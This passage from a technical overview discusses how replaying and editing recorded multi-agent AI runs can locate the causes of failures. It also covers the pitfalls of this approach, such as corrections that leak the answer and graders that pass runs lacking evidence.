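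A harness can also record the results of completed actions and return them during replay without contacting the outside service. *Beyond Static Endpoints* (2026) does this for actions that change data, and disables replay if a repair would alter a completed action. This is safe, but it rules out replaying repairs that engineers care about, such as correcting a payment. If an agent paid 440 when it should have paid 400, the log contains only the service's response to the payment of 440.

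Editing only the conversation leaves the outside state unchanged, so the two can conflict. If an engineer changes the record to say that the agent paid 400 while the payment system still shows 440, the agent faces a contradiction that no real run would have produced. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that measuring the full effect of the mistake requires either starting before it happened or correcting both the record and the outside state.

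Outside services also change on their own. In one replay by Luan and colleagues, Wikipedia had received too many requests and refused one that it had answered in the original run. Their system reproduced the earlier steps exactly in every replay, but the same failure recurred only 81% of the time, compared with 68% when they reran the whole task.

### Corrections that supply the answer

An edit can make a run succeed by supplying a result the agent should have worked out itself. For example, a corrected plan might already contain the right margin. Investigators then blame the edited step for mistakes made elsewhere.

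*AgenTracer* (2025) runs this risk because it replaces agents' actions with guidance from an oracle that has privileged information. Bonagiri and colleagues measured how much such information can matter. In their main experiment, the model that wrote corrections could see the task's correct answer but was told not to use it directly. Its corrections repaired only 21.9% of failures on SealQA Hard, a set of difficult web questions. Hiding the answer lowered the repair rate there by 21 percentage points. The two figures may come from different samples, but they suggest that many of those repairs depended on knowing the answer. On programming tasks, hiding the answer slightly improved the results.

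Researchers can instead limit the correction to what the agent could have known. *ToolAnchor* (2026) bases each replacement decision only on the information available at that step. Canale and Soulis limit the correction to a single action with no free-text explanation, so the diagnosing model can't pass on a plan. Their edits that only made the agent read something it had skipped raised the success rate by 41 points on average, nearly as much as the 47 points from edits that redid the faulty action. An edit that sends the agent back to a document is better evidence of what was missing than one that writes the correct email for it.

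Another safeguard is to insert the same hint at a step not suspected of causing the failure. If the hint works equally well there, its content, rather than the choice of step, explains the repair. Luan and colleagues repaired 20.2% of failures by intervening at suspected steps, compared with 3.7% at random ones. But only the interventions at suspected steps included advice about the problem, so the difference could come from the location, the advice, or both.

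A run can also pass its test while the error remains. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years, and the agents never found the weather records. In an unedited rerun, they gave the accepted answer, 30%, with a note that it was based on general patterns. The grader counted the rerun as a success, although the agents still had no weather records.

### What replay shows about each kind of error

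| Kind | Useful change | What a reliable rescue shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced | Correct the component's output | The failure depended on that output | Whether the component broke its contract |
| Inherited | Replace the false document or brief | The failure depended on that material | Whether the component should have noticed |
| Propagated | Correct an early output and rerun the later steps | The early error affected the result | Which route the effect took |
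| Interaction | Change the handoff or the rule for coordinating | The arrangement contributed | Who, if anyone, had the duty to prevent it |

Like the but-for test, replay is poor at distinguishing an introduced error from a propagated one. In the margin run, replacing the extractor's 440 with 400 corrects the result, but so does replacing the analyst's 31.8% with 25%.

Replay can confirm a suspected inherited error but rarely uncovers one that nobody suspected. If the filing is out of date, every rerun that uses it will repeat the wrong figure, with no sign that a newer filing exists.

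Replay measures error propagation well when researchers can restore a clean version of the earlier work. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe a benchmark in which coding agents fix a series of bugs in the same software. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each one started from a correct version of the code, but only 36.5% when they continued from their own earlier work.

Interaction errors require changing more than one step, or something other than a step. *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (2026) looked for every minimal set of changes that would repair a failure. In 90 controlled cases, replaying one event at a time never found all of these sets. A single edit can also suggest the wrong cause, as replacing the costs extractor did in the currency example.

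*Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (2026) uses a design better suited to such cases. The researchers freeze the agents' earlier messages and continue the run with a coordination rule intact, deliberately broken or restored. Since the earlier messages don't vary, they can't explain a change in the result. An engineer could test the currency error similarly by freezing what both extractors read and running the analyst with and without a currency field. If the margin is right only with the field, the message format needs fixing.
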